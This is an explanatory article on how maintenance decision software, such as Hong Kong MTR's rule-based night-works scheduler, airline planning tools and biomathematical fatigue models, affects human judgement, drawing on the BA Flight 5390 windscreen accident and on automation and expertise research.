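# Algorithmic Decision Tools and Human Judgement in Aircraft and Rail Maintenance

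## What maintenance judgement is, and how a tool could weaken it

Aircraft and railways stay safe only if people keep inspecting, servicing and repairing them. Much of this work now involves software. Programs propose jobs for a night shift, name the component most likely to have failed, estimate how tired a worker is, and search pictures of engine parts or railway track for damage. The term "decision tool" covers all software that recommends, ranks, schedules or decides maintenance work, whether it uses fixed rules, statistics or machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples. Most tools in service do not use machine learning.

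Mechanics, meaning anyone who inspects, repairs or services the equipment, have long made maintenance decisions from experience and from what they can see. It is hard to tell whether a tool weakens that judgement without knowing how good it was before. A useful example is one night shift in Birmingham, which British investigators reconstructed almost hour by hour.

### A windscreen change on the night shift

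On 10 June 1990 British Airways Flight 5390, a BAC One-Eleven jet with 87 people aboard, was climbing through 17,300 feet on its way to Malaga when the captain's windscreen blew out. The rush of air pulled the captain halfway through the opening. Cabin crew held on to his legs while the co-pilot flew to Southampton. The plane landed 22 minutes after the windscreen blew out, and everyone survived.

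Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) traced the loss of the windscreen to its bolts. The One-Eleven's windscreen fits from the outside, so cabin pressure pushes it outward and only the bolts hold it on. According to the AAIB's *Report on the accident to BAC One-Eleven, G-BJRT over Didcot, Oxfordshire* (1992), 84 of the 90 bolts were about 0.026 inches too thin, and the other six were 0.1 inches too short. One man had chosen and fitted the bolts and signed for the job 27 hours before the flight.

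The shift maintenance manager had 33 years' experience in the Royal Air Force and British Airways and an exemplary record. It was his first night shift in about five weeks, and he had slept for an hour and a half that evening. Two of his engineers were away, and the four-man team that reinforced other night shifts did not work Fridays, which left five people, including him. He ate while doing paperwork, then worked on the windscreen himself between about 0300 and 0500, when human performance is at its lowest.

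The correct bolt for the windscreen was the A211-8D. The parts catalogue listed it, but the manager did not look because he thought the search would take too long and he trusted the bolts he had just removed. He took one to the store, compared it with the bolts in the drawers and correctly identified it as an A211-7D. However, the old bolts were themselves slightly too short, though they had held the previous windscreen for four years. The stores supervisor, who had been in the job for about 16 years, told him that the windscreen took 8Ds but did not press the point. The drawer held only four or five 7Ds, so the manager drove across the airfield to an unattended set of drawers in poor light. There he matched bolts by touch and by eye, without his reading glasses, and took A211-8Cs, which have the same thread pitch as 7Ds and 8Ds but are thinner.

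The thin bolts engaged in the nuts and then slipped. A torque screwdriver gives way at a set tightness, and the slip felt much like the screwdriver reaching that point. The bolt heads also sat too deep in their holes, which he apparently noticed and put down to oversized holes.

Nobody else checked the manager's work. British rules required a second, independent inspection for flying controls and for "vital points", where a single assembly error could destroy the aircraft, but a windscreen with 90 fasteners did not count as a vital point. Because the manager was the one who reviewed his shift's work, he also signed the release to service, the statement that maintenance has been done properly and the aircraft may fly. On this form, the statement was a pre-printed certificate beneath a one-line entry. No rule required a pressure test on the ground, so the windscreen was first tested on a passenger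 flight.

British Airways took the manager's record as proof of an isolated lapse. The AAIB thought it most unlikely that he had worked this way only once, because he still had an explanation for every step when investigators showed him the full list of his errors. The investigation's psychologist informally asked the other shift supervisors about the same list, and all but one found nothing unreasonable in it. The psychologist called the manager conscientious but pragmatic, and questioned the wisdom of "leaving the safety of aircraft entirely to individual judgement".

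The stores computer could have helped the manager that night by directing him to the right drawer once he typed in a part number, but he did not use it to find his bolts. He would still have needed the correct number, and the catalogue page was a poor guide to it because the drawing showed only the 7D bolt of the neighbouring window, while the 8D was listed in the text. Checks after the accident found short bolts on two more British Airways One-Elevens and on two of the four that another airline operated, so other people had made the 7D mistake too. Any comparison between a tool and a mechanic has to include how the mechanic performs at four in the morning on a shift that is two people short.

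### Facts that the tool does not hold

Context-aware judgement uses facts about the situation that the tool's data or rules do not contain. The manager made several such decisions on the same shift. British Airways did not need the aircraft the next day, so a program that ranked jobs by urgency might well have left the windscreen for later. The manager did the job that night because he knew that the morning shift was also short of people, that a team was coming in on overtime at 0630 to wash the aircraft, and that a wash team had found nothing to do the previous week. Earlier, when a visiting Boeing 737 needed an inspection before departure, he took a licensed engineer along so that the engineer could gain experience of the type, whereas a schedule that minimised working hours would have sent one person.

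His third use of local knowledge is more awkward. The maintenance manual called for a torque of 15 pound-force inches on each bolt. He had often found these bolts up to three turns loose at the re-check after 100 flying hours, so he set the screwdriver to 20. The looseness was real, and the AAIB later listed it among the problems that the station had failed to report. His remedy was a private change to a mandatory figure, which the psychologist considered completely out of place in aircraft servicing. (It did not cause the accident. In tests the thin bolts slipped at 12 or less, so they would have failed at either setting.)

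A context-aware decision can still be wrong, because the term only describes where the decision gets its facts. What counts as context also changes, since the wash booking and the staff shortage become data once somebody enters them into the scheduling program.

### What each kind of tool takes over

Five kinds of decision tool matter most in aircraft and rail maintenance in 2026. They take over different parts of the job.

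| Kind of tool | What it does | What it takes from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Chooses which jobs to do, when and with which staff, within rules that planners have set | Ranking the jobs, and knowing why one of them can wait |
| Fault diagnosis | Reports fault messages from built-in tests, which are checks that equipment runs on itself, and may link them to likely causes | Forming an explanation of the fault and testing it |
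| Condition monitoring | Measures equipment continuously in use and raises an alert when readings suggest damage | Deciding when something deserves a closer look |
| Inspection | Searches parts or track for defects with cameras, lasers and other sensors | The search itself, and often the first opinion on whether a mark matters |
| Fatigue estimation | Estimates alertness from hours of sleep and work and the time of day, by a formula called a biomathematical fatigue model | The supervisor's or worker's own estimate of fitness for the job |

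These tools use different kinds of software. A built-in test usually applies fixed rules, a fatigue model is a formula, and programs that recognise cracks in photographs are the most likely to use machine learning. The technique often matters less for judgement than how the work is divided between the tool and the person. A fatigue model would have included the hour of the windscreen change and, if somebody had entered it, the manager's short sleep, but not the fact that he didn't have his glasses with him.

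### Four ways in which judgement could erode

An operator who brings in such a tool can keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or can change, what the tool proposes before it takes effect. This procedure does not ensure that the person is still exercising judgement, which can stop in four separate ways.

The most obvious change is that the tool takes over the decision. A planner who used to build the night's work list now receives one. Written procedures from before and after the change would show this, together with records of who made each choice and how often anyone altered the tool's output. The change does not necessarily reduce safety, since the tool may decide better. It matters which facts the planner used to consider and whether those facts can still affect the decision.

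A person may also keep the decision but defer to the tool. Automation bias means following a tool's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. Complacency means checking a tool's output less than its reliability warrants. A high rate of agreement does not prove either, because people should usually agree with a reliable tool. Researchers need to see what people do when the tool is wrong. Such cases are rare in service, so experimenters plant errors and compare people who have the aid with people who work without it, as they have done with inspectors.

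Deference also changes the arithmetic of double checking. The psychologist in the Flight 5390 investigation argued that if one person misses a fault once in 100 times, two people will both miss it once in 10,000:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The multiplication holds only if the two checks are independent. With a tool and a mechanic, the second figure has to be the chance that the mechanic misses a fault that the tool has already missed. If mechanics look closely only where the tool has raised a flag, that chance may be nearer to 1 than to 0.01, and the pair would then catch little more than the tool alone.

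Skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of use, is slower and harder to see because results stay good as long as the tool works. Researchers could look for it by testing the same mechanics without the tool, before it is introduced and again some years later, or by checking maintenance records for faults that keep returning after each repair. Comparing older and younger staff is less informative than it seems, because the younger staff may never have learned the skill.

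Finally, a mechanic may see that the tool is wrong but lack the authority or the time to act on it. An override is a person's decision to act against a tool's output. Evidence of this problem comes from how the organisation works: who may override the tool, whose permission they need, how many minutes they have before the equipment must go back into use, and what happened to the last person who tried. A low count of overrides could mean that the tool is excellent, that the workforce defers to it, or that workers have learned not to bother overriding it. Better training might help a great deal against skill decay, but it would do nothing for mechanics who lack the authority or time to act.

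### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about control rooms, is the classic statement of the worry. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, considered chemical plants and similar settings, with some examples from the flight deck, where a computer runs the process and a human operator stands by. She argued that the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the computer and taking over when it fails.

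Taking over from an automated system needs skill, and skill fades when people do not use it. Bainbridge applied this to thinking as well as to handling the controls. People retrieve knowledge easily if they use it often, and they build a working understanding of a process by acting on it and seeing the result. The operator takes over when something has gone wrong, and so needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first automated plants relied on the experience of operators who had once run them by hand, and that nobody could expect the next generation to have that experience.

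Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can be added, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and people do not monitor a system closely after it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her deepest objection was that confirming the computer's decisions are good is "an impossible task" for the operator, because the company installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator does.

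Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to maintenance. Her paper relies on other people's studies, none of which concerned mechanics, and much of it deals with processes that can run out of control within seconds or minutes. A mechanic with a grounded aircraft usually has longer than that, so the shock of suddenly having to take over matters less. Her point about knowledge transfers much better, because fault-finding depends on the kind of understanding that grows with use, and she named scheduling and diagnosis among the skills that need practice.

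People did not always give way to the machine in the studies she cited. In one, operators left the assignments to the computer when work was light but overrode it much more often when work was heavy. In another, operators performed worse with the computer's help because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added work. She recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, time on a simulator. She also recommended that computers reach decisions by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even where a faster method exists. She suspected that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to intervene, might need the most spending on training.

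*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument to training, procedures and design. Specialists in these fields tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability to remove or control. According to the paper, few of their usual solutions would work without it. Flight 5390 gives some support to both views. Variation in working practice led to the wrong bolts being fitted in the windscreen. In the air, the co-pilot decided not to put on his oxygen mask, because he would soon be down at 10,000 feet and needed to shout to the crew who were holding the captain. The AAIB judged that this was probably sensible, but added that the mask would have been essential above about 20,000 feet.

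### Formulas against experts

A long line of research in psychology gives reason to doubt Bainbridge's assumption that the judgement is worth preserving. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared the predictions of trained clinicians with those of simple statistical formulas using the same information, and found little to favour the clinicians. In the 1990s Grove and Meehl drew on 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. They compared the clinical method, in which a person thinks the case over and perhaps discusses it with colleagues, with the mechanical method, in which an equation or other fixed procedure turns the facts into a decision. They found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one.

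The advantage is smaller than that phrase suggests. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical techniques about 10% more accurate on average than human judgement. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical techniques did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies. Still, they cost little to run and do not get tired, so equal accuracy is often enough to justify using them.

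These studies were about people, but the likely reason for their result also applies to machines. An equation gives the same facts the same weight every time, while a person's weighting varies from day to day and probably also with the hour, such as at 0400. But the comparison tests only how well the clinician or the formula combines facts that somebody has already assembled. A mechanic can open a panel, smell burnt insulation or ask the crew what they heard, and so add facts that were not in the data. The research is no reason to give that part of the work to a formula.

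Meehl himself described a case in which such a fact should override the formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. "Broken leg" has become the standard name for a decisive fact that a formula lacks, and recognising one is the strongest kind of context-aware judgement. But people may think a fact is decisive when it is not. To the shift manager, his experience of loose bolts must have seemed a good reason to depart from the manual's torque figure.

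Suppose a tool is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, and mechanics override it 80 times. In 30 of those cases they correct a mistake, and in the other 50 they replace a right answer with a wrong one. The overrides raise the number of errors from 50 to 70, but some maintenance errors are more serious than others. If every override added an inspection that the tool had thought unnecessary, the 50 bad ones would have wasted some hours, and any of the 30 good ones might have prevented an accident. If the overrides had cancelled inspections instead, the good ones would have saved some hours, but any of the bad ones might have led to an accident. This is a reason to make it easier for a mechanic to add a check than to remove one.

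Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein studied the skill of firefighters and other experienced professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when two requirements are met. The work must be regular enough that the signs an expert notices have a stable connection with what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either requirement is met.

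Only some maintenance work meets these conditions. A mechanic who traces an electrical fault, replaces a part and reruns the test learns within minutes whether the guess was good. Choosing bolts for a windscreen gives no such quick feedback. The manager had changed about six One-Eleven windscreens at British Airways, none of them in the previous two years or so, and the wrong bolts that he copied had been in service for four years without trouble. The AAIB cited industrial studies that counted 400 to 600 near misses for every serious accident, so a bad habit can continue for a very long time before it causes one. On the Kahneman and Klein test, intuition about such jobs deserves little trust, and a tool that required the part number would not have displaced any judgement worth keeping. Intuition about fault-finding deserves more trust, but a tool that supplies the diagnosis can weaken it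 in a way that is easy to miss, because the mechanic no longer makes the guess that the next test would have confirmed or corrected.

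## Hong Kong's metro: software that schedules the night's repairs

The shift manager in Birmingham chose his own jobs for the night, partly from what he knew about the next morning's staffing. On Hong Kong's metro, planners from several departments used to choose each night's jobs together at a weekly meeting. In 2004 the operator, MTR Corporation, began using a program to produce the first draft of the schedule.

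In *Engineering Works Scheduling for Hong Kong's Rail Network*, Chun and Suen (2014) describe the second version of the scheduling program, which MTR brought into full use in July 2013. Andy Chun worked at the City University of Hong Kong, which built the program, and Ted Suen was MTR's chief information officer. They call the program an "AI Engine". It searches for a schedule that obeys rules written by people and does not use machine learning.

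Hong Kong's trains stop for only four to five hours a night. MTR had to fit more than 2,600 maintenance and building jobs a week into those hours, and over 200 of them needed exclusive use of a stretch of track. More than 10,000 people did the work.

### Conflict checks when a request comes in

Each job starts when someone in an MTR department or at a contractor submits a request through a web form. The program immediately checks the request against its rules, using a model of the railway that includes tracks, power lines, trains, equipment and staff.

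Some rules are simple, such as the one that stops two jobs from using the same piece of track. Others concern electricity, because an engineering train, which carries crews and materials to the site, may need the power on while people working close to the line need it off. On the commuter lines, the sections of overhead power line do not match the sections of track, so two jobs can conflict even when they are well apart. Noisy outdoor jobs in the same area share a noise limit, and an engineering train must have a route to its site that avoids other crews' work.

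If the program finds a conflict, the applicant can immediately try another night. Applicants used to wait for the weekly meeting and had to apply again if the planners turned them down. Chun and Suen say that the instant answer can save weeks. *Application of Artificial Intelligence for a Computerized Maintenance Scheduling System*, Lai and Chun's account of the first version, adds that the program also suggested corrections, but people still had to settle many conflicts by negotiation.

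### How the program builds a week

Chun and Suen treat the weekly schedule as a constraint-satisfaction problem, which consists of variables, the values each variable may take, and constraints that rule out certain combinations of values. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any constraint. In MTR's case, one variable records whether the program approves a request, and another records whether it combines that request with a different one. If a job needs two of five possible nights, for example, further variables record which nights it gets.

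A schedule must satisfy every hard constraint, and these include all the safety regulations and legal requirements. Soft constraints are preferences that can be traded off against one another. Chun and Suen mention soft constraints but do not list any.

The program takes requests in order of priority, and earlier requests before later ones, which is how the human planners had worked. It goes through the list twice:

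1. In the first pass it approves as many requests as it can, then combines jobs that can share equipment.
2. In the second pass it returns to the requests that did not fit and tries to place them with the equipment that the combining has freed.

An example shows why the second pass helps. Suppose MTR has one engineering train, two nights and three jobs that each need the train for one night. The most urgent job is to replace a worn rail. The second is to replace sleepers, the beams under the rails, on the next stretch of track. The third is to repair a weld several kilometres away.

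Each job can go on Monday, go on Tuesday or wait, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible schedules. The train can serve only one booking a night, and 13 of the 27 schedules respect that limit. None of the 13 includes all three jobs. If the rules allow the rail and sleeper jobs to share the train because they are next to each other, four more schedules become possible, and two of those include everything. The program reaches one of them like this:

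| Stage | Monday | Tuesday | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass, before combining | Rail | Sleepers | Weld |
| First pass, after combining | Rail and sleepers | Train free | Weld |
| Second pass | Rail and sleepers | Weld | None |

Scheduling the most urgent job first is quick and planners can follow it, but it does not guarantee the best schedule, since one urgent job may tie up equipment that two less urgent jobs could have shared. The first version also used a genetic algorithm, which creates new trial schedules by mixing the best of the earlier ones. Chun and Suen do not mention one in their account of the second version.

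The program produces each weekly schedule three weeks ahead, and in the meantime crews cancel and emergencies come up. When a late request arrives, the program first tries to fit it in without changing the approved jobs. If it can't, it tries to combine the new job with an existing one, checks the rules again, and repeats this until the schedule works or it runs out of options. Chun and Suen call this iterative repair.

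Equipment can fail too. The Legislative Council's *East Rail Line Engineering Train Incidents* (2025) describes two nights, in February and April 2025, when equipment on engineering trains malfunctioned after the crews had finished their work. If the only train in the example broke down on Monday night, the weld repair would have to wait, even if the program had combined the other two jobs well.

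### Adding a limit on consecutive nights

Suppose the rail job and the weld repair need the same welders, who have already worked the four nights before Monday. Under the finished schedule, they would work a fifth night and then a sixth. The schedule would be the same if they had just come back from a week's leave, because none of the rules refers to earlier nights.

Now a planner adds a hard constraint that nobody may work more than five nights in a row. Both schedules that included all three jobs break this rule, since each needs the welders on Monday and Tuesday. The program keeps the more urgent rail job and postpones the weld.

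The planner could make the limit a soft constraint instead. One common method assigns a penalty to every breach and looks for the schedule with the lowest total penalty. If a sixth night carries 3 points and postponing the weld repair carries 5, the program sends the welders out on Tuesday. If the planner raises the penalty for a sixth night to 8, the program postpones the repair and they stay at home. The program only compares the two numbers. The planner decides how hard people may work by choosing 3 or 8, without seeing the welders on the night.

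Chun and Suen mention no constraint on fatigue or morale. This does not show that crews worked too many nights, since MTR may limit working hours through its rosters or in some other way. A limit on nights worked would not have been difficult to include, because the program already modelled staff and MTR could add rules without changing the code. However, counting nights is a crude measure compared with a biomathematical fatigue model, and morale is even harder to turn into a rule.

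### What the planners do now

Before the program, the planners kept the rules in their heads and worked out the schedule in a meeting, by arguing and calculating. Lai and Chun say this took several senior managers several hours a week. Now the program produces the schedule before the meeting, and Chun and Suen write that the meeting serves "purely to vet the AI results for final approval".

People at MTR therefore still review the schedule, but the tool now makes the decision that the planners used to make. Neither paper reports how often the meeting changes the draft, so it is unclear how much judgement the planners still exercise. When planners had to ask for a night's work from a particular crew at the meeting, they had an obvious moment to mention that the crew was worn out. Now they have to spot the problem in a finished schedule and ask everyone to reopen it. Bainbridge doubted that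 people could usefully confirm a computer's decisions. MTR's planners are better placed than her control-room operators because they have three weeks before the work starts, but they too see mainly the result.

The builders have good arguments for the program. Most planners specialised in one part of the railway, so no single planner knew all the rules on track, power and trains. The program checks every rule for every request, and checks them again after a late change, when a busy person might skip a few. Formulas did well at this sort of task in the research on clinical prediction. The rules also stay with the company when an experienced planner retires. Chun and Suen say the planners save several person-days a week, which they can spend on the conflicts that people have to negotiate.

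Chun and Suen also claim that checking all the rules all the time eliminates any potential for human oversights. This goes too far, because people wrote the rules and testing showed that they had missed some. MTR started the new booking system without the scheduling program in November 2012 and collected real requests for several months. When testers ran the program on this data, they found gaps in its rules and settings that needed adjusting. Chun and Suen do not describe these gaps. The program ran in parallel with the existing process from May 2013 and took over in July.

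A rule missing from the program stays missing every week until somebody notices, so it can cause more bad bookings than a planner who forgets a rule once. Planners are the most likely to notice, but they now spend less time building schedules. Chun and Suen report that the program needed no maintenance after July 2013, but this covers less than a year and refers only to the software. MTR keeps the rules separately and can change them at any time, so the report does not show how many more missing rules were found.

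All the benefit figures come from the people who built or bought the system. Chun and Suen estimate the productivity gain at more than US$1 million a year, and say that faster dispatching gives crews an extra 30 minutes to work each night. METRO Magazine's *Hong Kong rail uses artificial intelligence to deploy engineers* (2014), a summary of a New Scientist report, reports the same 30 minutes but values them at $800,000 a year. Lai and Chun estimated that the first version made planning track access at least 51% more efficient.

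Lai and Chun's most concrete figures are for bookings to enter the track area on foot. Before the system was introduced, nobody turned up for about 30% of these bookings, compared with 4.1% in February 2005. The rate of unscheduled access fell from about 50% to 6.4%. These large improvements came from the whole booking system, of which the scheduler is one part.

Chun and Suen also credit the program with helping MTR to run 99.9% on time. They do not compare this figure with earlier years, and trains were already 99.7% punctual in 2004, when the first version started work. Neither paper compares accidents, injuries or faulty repairs before and after the program was introduced. There is good evidence that planning became faster and fewer bookings were wasted, but none on whether the planners' judgement got worse or the work got safer.

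### Less time and fewer people

The program could make better use of the hours available for repairs each night, but could not extend them. In November 2022 a metal barrier beside the track failed at Yau Ma Tei station, and in December part of a train coupler failed on another line. *MTR Putting in Over $65 Billion to Enhance Railway Maintenance* (2023) presents the findings of an expert panel that MTR Corporation appointed after these two incidents.

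The panel reported that effective maintenance time could be as little as two hours a night. It expected demand for track at night to exceed supply on several lines during some future periods. About 11% of posts were vacant in 2022, up from about 6% in 2017, and MTR was filling the gaps with overtime, temporary labour and staff from other teams. The panel found that MTR had generally kept up with its maintenance, and saw no direct link between the staff shortage and the major incidents. But it warned that overtime and moving people between teams might harm morale and efficiency. In some trades, MTR had postponed scheduled maintenance for lack of staff. The department responsible for the equipment approved each delay and chose the precautions, and the panel wanted more independent checks on these decisions.

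The Yau Ma Tei failure also shows a limit of any scheduler. The investigation traced it largely to the company's incomplete equipment register, and MTR then surveyed everything beside its tracks to fill the gaps. Software can rank only the jobs people have entered, and people are less likely to request an inspection of a barrier that is missing from the register.

People also still decide which jobs matter most. When a cracked rail disrupted services in April 2024, lawmakers wanted more frequent ultrasonic checks, which use sound waves to find cracks inside the metal. According to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong's MTR Corp says limited repair time may prevent more ultrasonic checks for tracks*, MTR's Tony Lee replied that this would be difficult because many other jobs needed the same hours. A scheduler can take jobs in order of priority only after someone has set the priorities.

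At a hearing in December 2024, recorded in the Legislative Council's *Minutes of meeting* (2024), MTR's managers said that the vacancy rate for maintenance staff had not improved much, even though they had added more than 200 people that year, because the company had also created several hundred new posts. About 30% of maintenance workers were on contract. One lawmaker, Luk Chung-hung, worried that some agency workers filling vacancies might have a day job and then come in for a few hours at night, though he gave no figures. If he was right, a limit on consecutive nights would miss part of the problem, since a count of MTR shifts does not include work for another employer.

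MTR planned to spend around HK$500 million over ten years on ways to lengthen the working period, such as earthing the power supply by remote control. It has also sometimes closed stations or ended services early for repairs. Its new maintenance vehicles automate lifting and carrying, but not decisions. The Standard's *MTR unveils new maintenance vehicles to improve efficiency* describes a maintenance train that needs about 30% fewer workers for short rail replacements, and machines that each replace more than 30 sleepers a night, three times as many as a crew can by hand.

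It is unclear whether the 2013 scheduler is still in use. The panel did not discuss it, focusing instead on a new company-wide equipment database that MTR planned to try out on one line in November 2023. In a 2025 tender notice, *Provision of AI Train Route Planning System at EAL*, MTR sought a supplier for a system to plan where passenger and engineering trains on the East Rail Line stand overnight, and expected completion in late 2026. Chun and Suen's program already chose parking places for passenger trains, so MTR apparently wanted either a replacement or a system that could do more.

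### Planning software at airlines

Airlines have begun to buy planning software too. IAG (2026), the group that owns Aer Lingus and British Airways, announced in May that Aer Lingus was rolling out a program called AISmartPlan after a trial. The program uses flight schedules, aircraft availability and "workforce constraints" to match mechanics to aircraft. Planners can then change the result by dragging jobs on a screen. The airline's planning manager said that work that used to take hours each day now takes minutes, and that he had far more confidence in the outcome. As at MTR, these are the customer's own claims, and IAG gave no figures on errors or delays.

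Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning* adds that the program includes a chat feature between planners and mechanics. Mechanics can use it to pass on facts the program lacks, but this helps only if the planner still has time to read the message and change the plan. The founder of AISmartPlan said the goal had always been to "fully automate maintenance planning". A fully automatic program would send an extra engineer to gain experience, as the Birmingham shift manager did, only if someone had entered training as one of its aims.

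Alaska Airlines (2026) took a slightly different approach with Tailsight, a planning program it developed over nearly two years with the company of the same name. The program accounts for labour, parts, the condition of the aircraft and what each maintenance station can do. The airline says its planners use it to generate, compare and refine several plans. Comparing plans probably uses more of the planner's judgement than approving a single finished schedule, because the planner has to find reasons for preferring one plan to another. Alaska has not reported how often its planners reject the program's highest-ranked plan.

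Both airlines call their software "AI-powered", but neither explains how much of it is machine learning and how much is the kind of search that MTR has used. Neither airline mentions fatigue in its announcement. Aer Lingus's workforce constraints could include a limit on consecutive nights, or they could cover only how many people are on shift and what work their licences allow.

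## Fatigue: what the models calculate and what they leave out

A limit of five consecutive nights, like the one in the Hong Kong example, treats every night as equally tiring. A biomathematical fatigue model, which is a formula and not machine learning, distinguishes between the hours of each shift. A company can run a month's roster through the model before anyone works it.

Most experience with fatigue models comes from pilots and drivers. In *Fatigue Risk Management in Aviation Maintenance*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Hobbs, Avers and Hiles (2011) noted that maintenance workers have unregulated hours and often work at night. Yet few maintenance organisations had the kind of fatigue programme common for flight crew and commercial drivers.

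### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Many fatigue models build on an idea that the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. As *Treatise on an alternative perspective on the two-process model of sleep regulation* explains, he assumed that two separate processes determine how readily a person falls asleep. Process S is a pressure to sleep that rises while the person is awake and falls during sleep. Process C is a daily rhythm that follows the body clock regardless of how much the person has slept.

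*Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* expresses sleep pressure as a number, H, between 0 and 1. Its equations lead to two formulas:

Awake: H = 1 − (1 − H₀) × e^(−t/18.2)

Asleep: H = H₀ × e^(−t/4.2)

H₀ is the pressure at the start of the period and t is the number of hours since then. The time constants, 18.2 and 4.2 hours, come from an experiment with eight healthy people. They mean that sleep removes the pressure much faster than waking builds it, so eight hours of sleep removes about 85% of it. Sleepiness is the pressure minus the body clock's contribution, x:

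Sleepiness = H − 0.1333 × x

For a worked example, let x be a simple wave that reaches +1 at 16:00 and −1 at 04:00. A mechanic who always sleeps from 23:00 to 07:00 wakes with a pressure of 0.093. One day he gets up at 07:00 as usual and goes to his first night shift without a nap. By 04:00 he has been awake for 21 hours:

H = 1 − (1 − 0.093) × e^(−21/18.2) = 0.714

Sleepiness = 0.714 + 0.133 = 0.847

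Suppose he sleeps from 08:00 to 13:00 after each shift. The last row of the table is the same except that he gets up at 10:00 on the day before the fourth night, after only two hours of sleep.

| Moment | Hours awake | Sleep pressure | Sleepiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00 on an ordinary day | 9 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 04:00, first night | 21 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 04:00, fourth night, after five hours' sleep | 15 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
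| 04:00, fourth night, after two hours' sleep | 18 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Under this formula, he is sleepier on the first night than on the fourth, provided he gets his five hours of sleep, because he has been awake for longer. The formula also takes almost no account of earlier days' sleep. He wakes with a sleep pressure of 0.23 after the first day's sleep and 0.22 after the second and third, as if repeated short sleep had no cumulative effect. Commercial models therefore add a record of earlier sleep or work.

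The two rows for the fourth night have the same roster, so a model that uses only the roster would give them the same score.

### From a formula to a score

The Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness model (SAFTE) began as a project of the US Army and Air Force. A program called the Fatigue Avoidance Scheduling Tool (FAST) applies it to work schedules and calculates a score for "effectiveness", an estimate of reaction speed and alertness. Higher scores are better, and the score of someone who always gets eight hours of good sleep peaks at 100.

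*Validation and Calibration of a Fatigue Assessment Tool for Railroad Work Schedules* (Hursh, Raslear and colleagues, 2008) equates a score of 70 roughly with being awake for 21 hours or having a blood alcohol level of 0.08. At that score, lapses of attention are about five times as frequent as in a well-rested person. The mechanic on his first night would score 70 at 04:00. A two-hour nap at 20:00 would improve his performance at 04:00 by 4% to 6%.

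SAFTE also accounts for sleep lost over previous days. For someone who wakes at 07:00 and is still awake at 04:00, the score is 65 after one day of five hours' sleep, 62 after two days and 57 after seven. The vendor, SAFTE-FAST, reports accumulated sleep loss as a separate score, the Sleep Reservoir, and treats 75 or less as a sign of fatigue risk. A Sleep Reservoir score of 75 is equivalent to missing about one full night's sleep.

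FAID, from the Australian company InterDynamics, adds up the effect of the hours worked over the past seven days, and a high score is bad. It shows well how fatigue builds over a run of night shifts, but it gives a low score to the first night shift after several days off, according to *Guidance information on the limitations of FAID* from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents. The mechanic's first night, which is right at 70 in SAFTE, could therefore look harmless in FAID. InterDynamics published a warning about this in 2017 and pointed users to another of its models for such cases.

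Many rail companies in Britain have used the Fatigue and Risk Index from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. Its fatigue index is the estimated percentage of people on a shift pattern who will feel very tired at some point during the shift. Its risk index is the chance of an incident divided by the chance on a standard pattern of two 12-hour day shifts, two 12-hour nights and four days off, so 1.4 means 40% more risk.

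### Scores and accidents on American railroads

The strongest evidence for these models comes from a study by Hursh and colleagues, funded by the US Federal Railroad Administration. Five freight railroads supplied records of accidents between January 2003 and mid-2005. Locomotive crew errors caused 405 of these, known as "human factors" accidents. Track or equipment problems caused another 1,015, and a tired crew should not make such accidents more likely.

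For each accident, the researchers obtained the crew's work history for the previous 30 days, more than 57,000 shifts in all. They did not know when people had slept, so a program called AutoSleep estimated the most likely sleep times, fitting up to eight hours a day around work, commuting and the railroad's usual time for calling crews in. SAFTE then produced a score for every half-hour of work and for the moment of the accident.

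The measure of risk is the share of accidents at a given score divided by the share of working time at that score. If fatigue made no difference, this ratio would be 1. At scores of 70 or below, it is 23% divided by 19%, or 1.21.

| Effectiveness score | Share of working time | Share of human-factors cases | Risk compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 42% | 35% | 16% lower |
| 90 or below | 58% | 65% | 11% higher |
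| 70 or below | 19% | 23% | 21% higher |
| 50 or below | 2.7% | 4.5% | 65% higher |

Risk rose steadily as the score fell, with a correlation of −0.93. For accidents caused by track or equipment, the correlation was only −0.14, as one would expect if the score reflects fatigue. The model also predicted risk better than time of day alone. Risk rose by less than 20% at the worst time of day, compared with 65% at the lowest scores. Some errors typical of tired people, such as passing a stop signal, were more common than expected at scores of 70 or below, though there were too few cases to test this properly.

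These results are good grounds for choosing one roster over another, but weaker grounds for judging a particular shift. The correlation of −0.93 compares the averages of six score bands, so it does not show that the model can predict individual accidents. About 77% of the human-factors cases happened at scores above 70. Hursh and colleagues say that a model using only work schedules is unsuitable for determining how tired a particular person is.

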